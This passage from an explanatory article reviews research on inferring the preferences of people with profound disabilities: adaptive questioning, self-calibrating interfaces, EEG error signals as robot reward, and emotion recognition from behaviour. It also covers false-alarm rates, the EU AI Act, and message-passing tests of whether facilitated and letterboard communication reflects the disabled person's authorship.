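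They then subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the computer should stop asking when the penalty for even the best remaining question exceeds the information it would provide. In the tea example, suppose the penalty for the woman's effort in pressing is 0.15 bits.

| How sure the computer is already | Expected information from another press | After subtracting the cost | What it does |
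|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 bits | 0.13 | Asks |
| 80% | 0.18 bits | 0.03 | Asks |
| 94% | 0.07 bits | −0.08 | Stops |

If her first two presses agree, the computer stops after the second. If they disagree, its estimate returns to 50% and it asks again. A designer could also raise the penalty for each question as the evening goes on, so that the computer asks fewer questions when she is tired.

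In simulations, robots that used this scoring learned faster than those that used the older method, and people who tried it with a real robot found its questions easier. The evidence for the stopping rule is weaker. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that the rule stopped close to the best moment in four tasks, but the users were simulated. The penalty for asking a question in those tests was lower when the two options differed mainly in one respect, so it reflected how easy the question was to interpret, not how tiring it was to answer.

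The rule could also treat people with the least reliable signals unfairly. Someone whose presses go the intended way 65% of the time provides at most 0.07 bits per press. If the rule requires more than 0.15 bits per press, the computer would never ask this person anything and would decide everything from its prior. A designer who sees this should look for a better switch or a more reliable movement, or ask about fewer but more important things. Bits measure only how much the computer learns, and an answer about pain can matter far more than an answer about tea that provides the same number of bits.

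### When nobody knows what the signals mean

Everything so far depends on knowing which signal means yes, but for some people, nobody knows. A man may make two distinct head movements without anyone knowing whether they mean anything. *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) describes why this is hard for a computer to learn. The computer has to interpret a person's signals to find out what they want, but to learn how to interpret those signals, it needs examples labelled with what the person wanted. Engineers usually solve this with a calibration session, in which they instruct the person to signal "left" or "yes" many times, but this doesn't work with someone who doesn't understand the instruction.

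Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, proposed a method that needs neither instructions nor knowledge of the person's goal. They assume that people give more consistent commands when a device responds in a way that makes sense to them, and more erratic ones when it doesn't. The computer tries different ways of translating signals into actions and keeps those that make the signals more consistent. It scores each translation by

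*H*(signal) − *H*(signal | situation before and after)

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. The first part is high when the person uses a variety of signals. The second is low when someone who saw only what happened could work out which signal the person had given. The difference between them is known as mutual information.

Suppose the man with two head movements can run a fan and a lamp. If turning left always starts the fan, turning right always starts the lamp, and he turns each way half the time, the first part is 1 bit, the second is 0, and the score is 1. If the devices come on at random, the computer can't tell from them which way he turned, so the second part is also 1 and the score is 0. The score is also 0 if he only ever turns left, because the first part is then 0.

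The computer starts with a random translation and lets the person use it for ten attempts at a task. A small neural network estimates that translation's score from the recorded signals and their results. A second program uses all the scores so far to choose the next translation, and the cycle repeats.

Reddy and colleagues first checked the score against existing recordings of people typing by eye gaze, steering a simulated robot arm and landing a spacecraft in a game. The recordings contained more than 540,000 time steps. In four of the five sets, a higher score went with better performance, and the average rank correlation was 0.43. One set of game recordings at first gave the opposite result. Software had helped those players by ignoring commands that would have crashed the spacecraft, which reduced their control from moment to moment but gave them more influence over where it landed.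 The correlation became positive when the researchers measured the effect of each command at the end of the game. Anyone using the score therefore has to know in advance whether the person is trying to affect the next second or the next several minutes.

The researchers then tested learning from scratch with 12 people who moved a cursor to a target using a mouse. The computer rotated the mouse's direction by an unknown angle and tried up to 30 angles with each person in under half an hour. The participants reached the targets much faster than with random angles, and the rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87. They also agreed more strongly that the system had improved over time (an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for random angles), but did not feel significantly more in control.

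The method usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which makes the cursor move the opposite way from the mouse. People can learn to reverse their movements to compensate. The same thing would happen with the fan and the lamp, because swapping them gives exactly the same score. But reversing yes and no would be dangerous for someone who can't adapt or complain. The score alone can't prevent this, so a carer would have to add something known independently, such as that the man always pushes away an ice pack, and check which movement he makes when the computer offers him one.

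In the hardest test, one of the researchers landed the spacecraft using hand gestures. After 200 attempts, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed in the right place. The translation had eight adjustable numbers, more than in any other experiment. Reddy and colleagues suggest trying the method with people who are completely paralysed. But their participants could all use a mouse or move their fingers, wanted to complete a task, and made hundreds of attempts. At ten presses a week, 300 attempts would take more than six months even if each needed only one press.

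A high score doesn't show that a signal is deliberate, either. If the lamp startles the man and his head jerks to the right, anyone who knows that the lamp is on can predict the movement, so the score rises. Someone would have to test whether he still turns right when the lamp is off and turning would switch it on.

### Finding the meaning and the choice together

Other methods, called self-calibrating, consider each thing the person might want and check which one would make the signals consistent. Suppose a woman makes two sounds, "ah" and "mm", and nobody knows what they mean. A computer lights up pictures of tea, coffee, juice and water several times in a mixed order. She says "ah" nearly every time the juice lights up and "mm" nearly every time anything else does. If she wants juice, her sounds are consistent, with "ah" meaning yes and "mm" meaning no. If she wants tea, they are inconsistent,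 because she says "mm" for coffee and water too. The computer can therefore infer both that she wants juice and that "ah" means yes.

This would fail with only two pictures. If she says "ah" for tea and "mm" for coffee, she may want tea and mean yes by "ah", or want coffee and mean yes by "mm". Even with four, the computer has to assume she is asking for one of them. Someone who dislikes juice and is happy with the rest would produce the same pattern. Giving her the juice and watching whether she drinks it or pushes it away would help show which is true.

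Earlier self-calibrating systems chose from a short list in this way. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) extended the idea to a continuous range of possibilities, using brain recordings from 29 people who kept one face in mind while looking at others. For each face a person might be thinking of, the program checks how well the recordings predict that face's similarity to the ones on the screen, then selects the face with the best predictions. In a separate study with 53 people, the faces it generated were indistinguishable from the targets. The method needs no labelled examples, but the people recorded had followed an instruction to remember a face, so it has not been shown to work with someone who can't follow instructions.

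Other researchers have studied the opposite problem, in which the computer has information and must find signals the person can understand. *LIMIT* (2023) gives the example of a device that uses lights to guide someone to their phone, although they haven't agreed beforehand what the lights mean. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024) also adapts the signals to each user over repeated interactions. This approach could help a woman who never responds to the spoken question about tea. She may have no preference, or she may not realise she is being asked something. A computer could try a light, a tone or the smell of tea to see whether any makes her answers more consistent.

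## Can a system learn from reactions the person did not intend as answers?

The woman who never responds to the question about tea may still wrinkle her nose when the cup arrives. Her heart may beat faster, and electrodes on her scalp might detect a change in her brain activity. A computer that could read these reactions could learn from people who never answer questions, without tiring them. Researchers have tried recording the brain signals that follow a mistake. They have also trained programs to read the faces, movements, sounds and heartbeats of people with PIMD.

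### Brain signals that follow a mistake

When someone notices a machine doing the wrong thing, their brain produces a characteristic electrical signal called an error-related potential, usually within about half a second. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this signal using electrodes in a cap, although the signal is small and other brain activity often hides it. An error-related potential occurs whether or not the person is trying to communicate, unlike the attempted speech that speech-decoding implants pick up.

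Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these signals to train a simulated robot arm. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis, describes the same method, task and recordings, so the two works count as one study. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Here, a small neural network examined two seconds of EEG at a time and estimated *p*, the probability that the recording contained an error signal. The arm then received

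reward = 1 − *p*

Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward for a robot arm that had to pick up a red can from among a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread, and put it in a marked place. If a network was 90% sure that the person had noticed a mistake, the reward was only 0.1.

| What the arm was rewarded for | Success rate in the last third of training |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task, with penalties for collisions | 0% |
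| The same, plus the reward from brain signals | 39% |
| The same, plus a hand-written reward for following a good path | 54% |

The recordings came from 12 people. For most of them, the network distinguished error signals from other activity 70–90% of the time, but for a few it did little better than guessing.

An unreliable reward can still be useful because its mistakes average out. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time and, for simplicity, gives a reward of either 1 or 0. An action the person accepts gets 0.8 on average, and one that seems wrong to them gets 0.2, so a few attempts at each will usually show which is better. If the network is right only 55% of the time, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes more than 50 times as many attempts. The simulated arm had 150,000 time steps to learn from, but a voice assistant that opens one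 window a night has only 365 attempts a year.

The study also shows less about human preferences than its title suggests, because nobody watched the arm. The 12 participants had watched a different robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment, and Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from it during the simulation. Something other than the participants must have determined which of the arm's movements counted as mistakes. The result shows that a robot can learn from a reward this noisy, but not that it learned what any of the participants wanted. Kim and colleagues do not report whether any of them had a disability.

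The researchers tested the network on each person after training it on the others, so a new user would not need to follow instructions in a calibration session. This is an advantage for a person with a severe disability, but it works only if their brain signals resemble other people's, and a brain injury or epilepsy may change those signals. The person also has to know what the machine was supposed to do. Someone who does not know that the arm should avoid the cereal box has no reason to react when it knocks the box over.

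Even a clear error signal can be misleading, because it may mean only that something unexpected happened. If the man with the head switch expects his lamp to come on and the fan starts instead, his brain may produce an error signal even if he is pleased to have the fan.

### Two people in a kindergarten

People with PIMD show pleasure and distress in very individual ways, and a new carer may need months to learn what one person's movements and sounds mean. INSENSION, an EU-funded project, tried to shorten this period with a system that watches a person and interprets their behaviour. *Recognition of Behaviour Patterns for People with Profound Intellectual and Multiple Disabilities* (Dovgan, Valič and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the system with two people at their kindergarten. Cameras, microphones and a wristband recorded them during ordinary activities, and software converted each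 ten seconds of recording into a list of facial expressions, gestures, sounds and bodily signals.

Each ten-second clip also had two labels, one for the person's inner state (pleasure, displeasure or neutral) and one for any attempt to communicate (comment, demand, protest or none). The program learned to predict these labels from the list.

Most clips were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right on 75% of the first person's clips. To avoid rewarding this, Dovgan and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of clips labelled correctly in each class, averaged across the classes. Always answering "neutral" gets 100% of the neutral clips right and none of the others, so with three classes the balanced accuracy is 33%, the same as guessing.

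| What the program predicted | Classes in the data | Chance | Best balanced accuracy | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's inner state | 3 | 33% | 62% | 44% |
| Second person's inner state | 2 | 50% | 69% | 39% |
| First person's communication | 3 | 33% | 76% | 65% |
| Second person's communication | 4 | 25% | 62% | 50% |

Relative to chance, the program recognised the first person's inner state slightly better than the second's. Its score for the second person was higher, at 69%, but it only had to tell pleasure from neutral, because nobody had recorded any displeasure. The communication scores depend on very few examples. The second person's data included just five clips of protest, so recognising one more would have raised that person's communication score by five percentage points.

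All four figures are also the top scores from 1,280 experiments, in which the researchers tried different features and learning methods for both people and both kinds of label. The top score from so many experiments is likely to be partly luck. If 320 worthless programs scored 50% on average, with a standard deviation of three points, the best of them would probably score about 59%. The real programs all used the same clips, so luck would have varied less between them, but a fair estimate would still need new clips that were not used to choose the best program.

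The first person's scores may also be too high. The wristband data were missing for 409 of this person's 745 clips, and the researchers filled the gaps with a model that used the labels as one of its inputs. If they did this for the test clips too, the filled-in data contained hints about the labels the program was supposed to predict.

The carers also supplied rules for reading each person, and a computer adjusted the thresholds. On their own, these rules scored 48% and 61% for inner state, below the best programs. Perhaps the carers noticed things they couldn't put into a rule, or the software missed what they saw. Dovgan and colleagues report that the software sometimes failed to detect the person because carers moved around and stood in front of the camera.

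### Movements, weather and heartbeats

*Machine learning-based classification of the movements of children* (Herbuela, Karita and colleagues, 2022) studied 20 pupils with PIMD or severe intellectual disability at a Japanese special school. In about 30 hours of sessions, an observer used a phone app to log what carers thought each behaviour meant. The app, described in *Integrating Behavior of Children with Profound Intellectual, Multiple, or Severe Motor Disabilities* (Herbuela, Karita and colleagues, 2021), also stored the time, place and weather. The team identified 676 movements, such as pointing, gazing and smiling, and four raters sorted the carers' interpretations into classes.

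With seven classes, including calling, interest, refusal and selecting, the best program was correct about 47% of the time. It often mistook selecting, the class closest to a preference, for interest. With two classes, the best accuracy was 76%. These classes recorded whether a movement called for the carer to do something, such as attend to a need, or only drew the carer's attention. They did not distinguish liking from disliking, so a program could classify a girl's movement correctly without indicating whether she wanted a drink or wanted it taken away.

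Adding the time, place and weather raised the average accuracy with two classes from 62% to 72%. The program may have learned to recognise sessions, which is a simpler explanation than the weather affecting how children behave. Movements from one session share the same date, room and air pressure, and may often have the same interpretation. If a session's movements were in both the training and the test data, the program could repeat the carer's earlier interpretation. The date was the most useful piece of information for the two-class task, which fits this explanation. Testing the program on children or days that were not in the training data would show how much it had learned about movements.

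In *A concept for emotion recognition systems for children*, a second Japanese team, Tanabe, Shiraishi and colleagues, studied one ten-year-old boy with cerebral palsy and profound intellectual disability. Apart from his eyes, he visibly moved only his tongue, and those occasional movements seemed involuntary. Sensors recorded his heartbeat and muscle activity during 40 minutes of physiotherapy, and the researchers noted his gaze, tongue movements and deep breaths from video. His therapist and two of the researchers watched the video, judged every ten seconds whether he seemed to want the therapist to do the same thing again, and rated their confidence. The team added up the three judgements, weighted by confidence, and labelled each period "negative", "not negative" or "unknown".

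The program scored 70%, while a stranger to the boy who watched the video scored 49%. These scores are F-measures, averaged over the "negative" and "not negative" labels. For each label, the F-measure combines the share of verdicts that were right with the share of matching periods that were found. The comparison favoured the program in two ways. It had trained on the three judges' labels, and the stranger had not. The researchers also divided the ten-second periods at random between training and testing, so the program could train on the moments just before and after those it was tested on. Dovgan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each continuous episode together when they divided their data.

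The boy's heart beat faster when the therapist stretched his muscles and he appeared to be in pain, but also when someone moved him from lying down to sitting up. A system that relied on heart rate alone might report distress every time someone sat him up.

### Newer models and devices

Later projects have used smaller equipment and more powerful models. The University of Notre Dame's *Fighting for nonverbal communication* describes the first use of Voice4PIMD, a home device with cameras, microphones and other sensors. The user was Haley Hilt, a 19-year-old who doesn't walk or speak. Her family can label her behaviour so that the device learns her signals, and the device is meant to send messages to their phones. The equipment costs less than $500, although training it for each person can be expensive. The university's Center for Research Computing describes a system that combines several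 kinds of data to predict what a person feels or needs. Neither account gives an accuracy figure.

General-purpose models that can interpret images have become better at reading faces. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares them with experts who rated the emotions in pictures of faces. The models had done worse than the experts on a standard test that made them list 25 emotions for each face, because a model that detected only three had to make up the other 22. When the researchers instead measured how likely a model was to answer "yes" for each emotion, the models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did.

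This ability may not transfer to people with unusual expressions. Haley makes a quiet "mmmm" when she is nervous, which a model trained on data from the general public might classify as contentment. *Transfer Learning with Real-World Nonverbal Vocalizations from Minimally Speaking Individuals* tested a similar transfer using sounds made by eight autistic people who spoke few or no words. Training a model on other collections of sounds before adapting it to the individual helped with only two of the eight. Today's models are much stronger, but no published study appears to have tested a multimodal model on people with PIMD.

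Much of the related research aims to improve diagnosis, which doesn't reveal everyday preferences such as whether someone wants the window open. In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using 400 home videos rated by clinicians, to help diagnose autism earlier. *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, found 46 studies on cognitive and related conditions, which mainly used AI to find biological markers, predict the course of a disease and improve diagnosis.

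### The program learns the carer's reading

All of the studies of people with PIMD are limited because nobody knows for certain what the participants felt. The programs learned from other people's interpretations, and the researchers then tested them against more interpretations of the same kind. A high score therefore means that a program's output matches the interpretations of carers or other observers.

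Suppose researchers score programs by how often they agree with carers, who judge correctly 80% of the time whether a woman is enjoying something. A program that copied the carers perfectly would score 100% but be right only 80% of the time. A program that agreed with them 70% of the time, and was equally likely to agree whether they were right or wrong, would be right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A program that judged the woman's enjoyment perfectly would score only 80%, so the researchers would reject it in favour of the copy.

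A program that learns from hundreds of clips can be more accurate than its labels because it can average out a carer's random slips, such as pressing the wrong button or looking away. But it can't correct a mistaken belief that the carers share. In Tanabe's study, the boy's parent thought he was unhappy when his eyes turned upwards. If that was wrong and the judges believed it too, the program would have learned the same mistake, and the test would have counted it as correct.

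More observers therefore help only if their mistakes differ. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that adding judges would bring the labels closer to the boy's true emotions, but judges who talk to one another or learn from the same therapist may make the same mistakes. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Attune & Stimulate-Checklist for Assessing the Emotional State* reports good agreement (coefficients of 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) between people who scored videos of 102 adults with severe to profound intellectual disability. This makes careless labelling less likely but, as with choice tests, doesn't show that the observers were right.

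The researchers also removed or ignored many of the hardest cases. Herbuela and colleagues dropped the behaviours whose meaning was unknown, and Tanabe and colleagues left the "unknown" periods out of the score. This makes sense when training a program to match a label, but such moments will still occur in daily life, and a program that has never learned to answer "unknown" will give one of its other answers instead.

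A system that copies an experienced carer's interpretations can still be valuable. Haley's grandfather is 83 and worries about who will understand her when he is gone. The University of Notre Dame also describes a Japanese hospital where ten nurses look after 160 people with PIMD. It would be useful for a device to tell a new nurse "her family usually takes this sound to mean she is nervous", and this wording would make clear where the interpretation came from. If the device said "I'm nervous" in the first person, the nurse could mistake the family's interpretation for Haley's own message.

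Checking the interpretation requires evidence that doesn't come from the carer. If a program reports that a woman enjoys hand massages, for example, staff could use a reinforcer test to see whether she will press a switch to get one. None of the three studies of people with PIMD compared its program's readings with what the participants chose or worked for.

*Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* reviews attempts to predict severe behaviour problems from signs such as heart rate and movement, measured by wearable sensors. These predictions are easier to check than predictions about feelings, because observers can see whether the person hits or bites someone. But such a system would not show what the person had wanted, and it would not detect unhappiness in someone who responds by becoming quiet and still.

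### Most alarms would be false

Displeasure is the most important reaction to recognise and one of the hardest to collect examples of. Good carers try to prevent it, and Dovgan and colleagues considered it unethical to provoke it. They had 82 displeasure clips for the first person, or 11% of the total, and none for the second. They tried adding clips to the rarer classes by copying existing ones or blending similar ones. This stops a program from ignoring a class but adds no new information about how a person shows displeasure. The second person had no displeasure clips to copy or blend, so a program trained on their data could only classify a cry of pain as pleasure or neutral.

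Alarms are also less reliable when the state they are meant to detect is rare. Suppose a program analyses 1,000 ten-second clips of a woman, just under three hours in total. It raises an alarm for 70% of the clips in which she is unhappy and correctly raises no alarm for 70% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 70%, about the same as INSENSION's best score for inner state.

| Clips in which she is unhappy | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
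|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (11%) | 77 | 267 | 78% |
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 294 | 95% |
| 10 (1%) | 7 | 297 | 98% |

If she is unhappy 2% of the time, the program would raise a false alarm about every 34 seconds. Staff would soon ignore the device or switch it off, and the program would still miss six of the 20 unhappy clips. Even if it raised false alarms on only 2% of the other clips, it would produce about 20 for every 14 correct alarms.

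Combining neighbouring clips would help somewhat. The program could wait until she seemed unhappy in three clips in a row. But mistakes would often affect several clips in a row too, because a shadow across her face or a new sitting position can last for minutes. Waiting would also miss brief reactions, such as a wince when someone moves her arm.

Better care would make the imbalance worse. If staff used the alarms to find out what upset her and stopped doing it, she would be unhappy less often. That would be good for her, but a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false, and the program would have even fewer examples of her unhappiness to learn from.

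### A reaction is not a choice

Even knowing exactly what someone feels would leave their preferences uncertain. A man may grimace during physiotherapy but still want it because he moves more easily afterwards. Another may laugh when tickled but not want to be tickled again. A reaction shows how something affects a person at that moment, but a choice also depends on what else is available and what the person expects to happen next.

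It can also be hard to tell what caused a reaction, as with Anna's smiles in the dementia study. If a woman frowns because of a stomach ache while her favourite song is playing, a computer that learned from the frown might stop playing the song.

Reactions also come after the event, whereas a person who can refuse beforehand doesn't have to go through something to show that they don't want it. A system that relies on reactions has to play a loud film to discover that someone hates it. Reactions, like choice tests, are therefore suitable only for things that someone can stop or undo.

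A choice gives the person control over what counts as an answer. The man with the head switch can decide not to press, or press again to correct himself, but he can't correct his heart rate. If a computer opens the window every time his pulse rises, it may be responding to a fever or an exciting football match.

Sometimes, however, a person can turn a reaction into a deliberate signal. INSENSION was designed so that its readings could, for example, switch a media player on or off. If music starts whenever a girl turns her head, she may learn to turn her head to ask for it. The music has to start quickly and consistently for her to notice the connection, which is harder if the program misses three turns in ten. Staff could check whether she is turning her head on purpose by disconnecting the music for a while, as in a reinforcer test.

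### Signals a person cannot withhold

Kim and colleagues recommend error-related potentials partly because they are "automatically and involuntarily generated", which lets a computer collect feedback without interrupting the person. For the same reason, someone wearing the cap can't choose which reactions to share, and staying quiet or keeping a straight face won't hide them. A person who can ask for the cap to come off still has some control, but a person with PIMD may have no way of asking and may not know that anyone is recording.

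The two people in the INSENSION study did not know about the experiment, which Dovgan and colleagues give as one reason it resembled everyday use. It also means that neither could have objected to it. As with the man's window presses, a person who lets a camera record a smile has not necessarily agreed to have the recording stored.

Systems that need a lot of data about one person increase the risk. Planned additions to Voice4PIMD include sensors sewn into clothes and an electronic nose that would detect urine in incontinence briefs. The device is designed to run AI models in the home, but its developers also built a pipeline that can send labelled recordings to cloud servers for further training. The University of Notre Dame reports that the videos might also help medical researchers, for example in a drug trial for Haley's condition. This could benefit her, but it is a different purpose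 from helping her family understand her and should require separate agreement. The recordings could also capture intimate care, visitors and staff.

The EU's AI Act covers many of these systems. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. Inferring displeasure from a face would count, and inferring a demand from a gesture probably would too. Detecting pain or tiredness would not, because the Act treats them as physical states.

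Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This could affect the places where researchers have studied people with PIMD. The Act exempts systems built only for scientific research, but a school that bought a finished product would have to rely on the medical or safety exception. The preamble gives therapeutic use as an example but doesn't mention communication aids, so a maker would have to show that helping teachers understand a pupil is a medical purpose. A care home is also a workplace, so a device that read the moods of passing staff would be a problem even if its use with residents was lawful.

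Outside schools and workplaces, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so it must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An organisation that uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it, but relatives who use one privately at home don't have to. A care home could put up a notice, but a resident with PIMD wouldn't understand it. She also can't object to a camera she doesn't know is there, so someone else has to decide when to switch it off.

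## When a human helper assists, how can one test whose message it is?

If someone spells "I want to live near my sister" while another person holds their hand, either of them could have written it. In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports a person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person types or points to letters. The method emerged in the 1970s and reached the United States around 1990. Its users are mostly autistic people who speak little or not at all. Supporters believe many of them can read and write but can't control their movements well enough to show it.

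In two later methods, the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate, the facilitator holds up a letterboard or keyboard and gives spoken prompts or gestures, usually without touching the person. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Controversial spelling therapy gets a new read from RFK Jr.'s team*, Soma Mukhopadhyay, the mother of an autistic boy, brought the rapid prompting method to the United States in 2001, and Elizabeth Vosseller, a Virginia speech pathologist, launched spelling to communicate. Readers attribute every word of a spelled message to the disabled person, whereas in co-construction both partners openly shape the meaning.

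### How someone can write without knowing it

A facilitator can steer a message while sincerely believing that the other person wrote it. *Controlled Studies*, a list on a website run by critics of facilitated communication, describes 2003 experiments on this by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow. In one, 19 students acted as facilitators and tried to sense a partner's answers from slight muscle movements. The partner was secretly working with the researchers and had not heard any of the questions. The students still got easy questions right more often than chance, and they thought the partner had contributed considerably to the answers. Those who believed in facilitated communication gave the partner more credit.

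In 1997, Kezuka used a strain gauge to show that a facilitator was applying force that guided a disabled person's hand around the correct key. Even without touch, someone holding a board can still give cues by tilting it, moving it slightly or changing their tone of voice. *Touch may reduce cognitive load during assisted typing* is open to the use of such methods but accepts that facilitators strongly influence the output in most cases. It also mentions a common comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended movements by people who knew the answers.

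### The message-passing test

In a message-passing test, the tester shows the person being helped something the facilitator can't see and asks that person to report it. This separates what the two people know. Watching them type or asking the facilitator can't settle who is writing.

*An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, 1993) reports one of the first such tests in the United States, run at a centre in New York State. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a critic's blog post, describes the procedure in detail. The centre's staff, who expected to prove that facilitated communication worked, chose the 12 people who seemed to communicate best with it and nine facilitators who firmly believed in it.

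The person and the facilitator sat at a table, with a screen that stopped the facilitator from seeing the person's picture. Each picture showed a familiar object, and the person had to type its name. In some trials only the person saw a picture. In others both saw one, and the pictures either matched or differed. The researchers also asked people to type without physical support. Judges unfamiliar with facilitated communication then scored the answers.

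Suppose the person sees a picture of a key.

| What the facilitator sees | What they type | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A key | "Key" | Either of them could have supplied the word |
| Nothing | "Key" | The person supplied the word |
| Nothing | A wrong word, or nothing | The message did not get through, but the reason is unclear |
| A cup | "Key" | The person supplied the word |
| A cup | "Cup" | The facilitator supplied the word |

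The trials with matching pictures can't show who is writing, but they are a useful check on the other trials. If the pair types correctly when both see a key and fails when only the person sees it, a broken keyboard or an unwilling participant is an unlikely explanation. The last row is the most informative, because anxiety might stop someone from typing "key" but can't explain why they would type "cup" when only the facilitator sees a cup.

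*The Telepathy Tapes*, a popular podcast, presented the same kind of result as evidence of telepathy. The host showed the speller and the facilitator different things, and the speller typed what the facilitator had seen.

### What the tests found

In Wheeler and colleagues' 180 trials, no participant typed a clearly correct name for their own picture. When the participant and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct names typed were for the facilitator's picture. No participant succeeded without a facilitator's help either.

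Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training, with the facilitators unable to see or hear the questions. None showed unexpected literacy or communication, although some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training. *Controlled Studies* lists three similar results from 1995:

- None of seven people tested by Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock communicated successfully.
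- Six of the eight people tested by Crews and colleagues passed no messages. Two seemed to pass some, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations.
- Hirshoren and Gregory collected 192 answers from 22 people, and at most two of the answers could have come from the disabled person.

These five studies tested 70 people in total, and none clearly showed that any of them had authored their messages. The list's compilers oppose the method, but *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, reached the same conclusion and called the evidence for facilitator control "unequivocal". Four years later, *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, found no newer tests of authorship and counted at least 19 organisations that warn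 against the method.

A few studies have reported more positive results. Olney (2001), in *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation*, had nine people play a vocabulary game with four answer choices per question. The researcher turned the monitor so that the person could see it and the facilitator could not. Four people scored between 41% and 70% in at least one round, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

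But when the same four answered ten questions each without physical support, they got nine of the 40 right, about what guessing would give. One person gave five of those nine correct answers. The researcher could also see the screen during the earlier rounds and sat beside the player, so unintended cues were possible. Olney considered the evidence too weak for a firm claim of literacy. Another review, *Facilitated communication since 1995* (2001), rejected two studies that claimed positive results from controlled tests.

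### Almost no tests of the letterboard methods

Nearly all this evidence concerns facilitators who touch the person. It gives good reason to doubt the letterboard methods, because a helper still takes part in every message, but it does not test them directly.

Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) looked for direct tests of authorship for their *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, their search found 5,856 studies that mentioned these methods or their variants, but none met the review's criteria for testing authorship. An earlier search by Schlosser's group found 108 studies that mentioned rapid prompting, none of which used a message-passing test.

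The reviewers excluded nearly all the publications after reading their abstracts and read only 25 in full, so the large number does not mean that thousands of attempts to prove authorship failed. One relevant test exists, but it involved a single person. A journal was about to publish it in 2018 when the mother who had acted as facilitator withdrew her consent because she thought readers could identify her. An abstract that is still online reports no evidence of authentic communication.

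Supporters of further research object that the review's criteria guaranteed it would find nothing. A study had to control what the facilitator and the user each knew, which excluded research on eye movements, finger movements and writing style. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) points out that the reviewers had predicted they would find few studies or none, and that some of them testify as experts in court cases about these methods. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia and the father of someone who uses spelling to communicate, compares the review to one about whether babies understand that hidden objects still exist. Such a review might find nothing if it accepted only recent studies of six-month-olds reaching for hidden objects, despite decades of other evidence.

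The analogy works only if we can answer the question from the other evidence. An empty review shows that nobody has published the most direct check of a method, but not that the method fails. Schlosser and colleagues call for controlled trials and advise people to stop using the methods until such trials succeed. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* defends this advice by citing the results for facilitated communication and the harm that follows when people attribute a message to the wrong person.

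### The eye-tracking study

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). Nine autistic people aged 14 to 26, all experienced letterboard users, wore glasses that recorded where they looked. A familiar assistant read them a text, asked up to 24 questions about it and held up the board without touching them. Some questions had one correct answer, and others were open, such as "What's something you've had to wait on?"

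On average, 94% of the letters the participants pointed to were correct for the word they were spelling, and within words they typically took just under a second to reach the next letter. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, usually by about half a second. In a simulation, random looking produced fewer such glances. The participants also paused longer before a new word and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, as fluent typists do.

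Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues from the assistant are unlikely to explain this. The assistant would have to signal one of 26 letters about once a second, and the participant would have to notice, interpret and act on each signal. If all the letters were equally likely, each signal would need to carry 4.7 bits.

That argument is strong against the idea that the assistant simply moved the board under a passive finger, but weaker against the idea that the assistant influenced which words the participants chose. Someone who can spell "sunflower" needs little help after "sunf", because the remaining letters are predictable. The participants might have paused before each new word to plan it or to pick up a cue. If they were good spellers but relied on the assistant for the words, that would still be an important discovery about their literacy, but it wouldn't prove that the opinions were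 theirs.

The study couldn't separate these explanations because the assistant knew every question. The researchers could keep the same glasses, board and assistant, but play half the questions to participants through headphones so that the assistant couldn't hear them. If participants still answered those questions correctly, the answers would be theirs.

Katharine Beals, one of the 2026 reviewers, makes a different objection in The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research*. Eight of the nine participants could say short phrases or sentences, so she argues that they should also have been able to say their answers aloud. This doesn't settle the question, because some people can say familiar phrases but have trouble planning the movements for new speech. Jaswal and colleagues report that none of the nine could answer open questions aloud.

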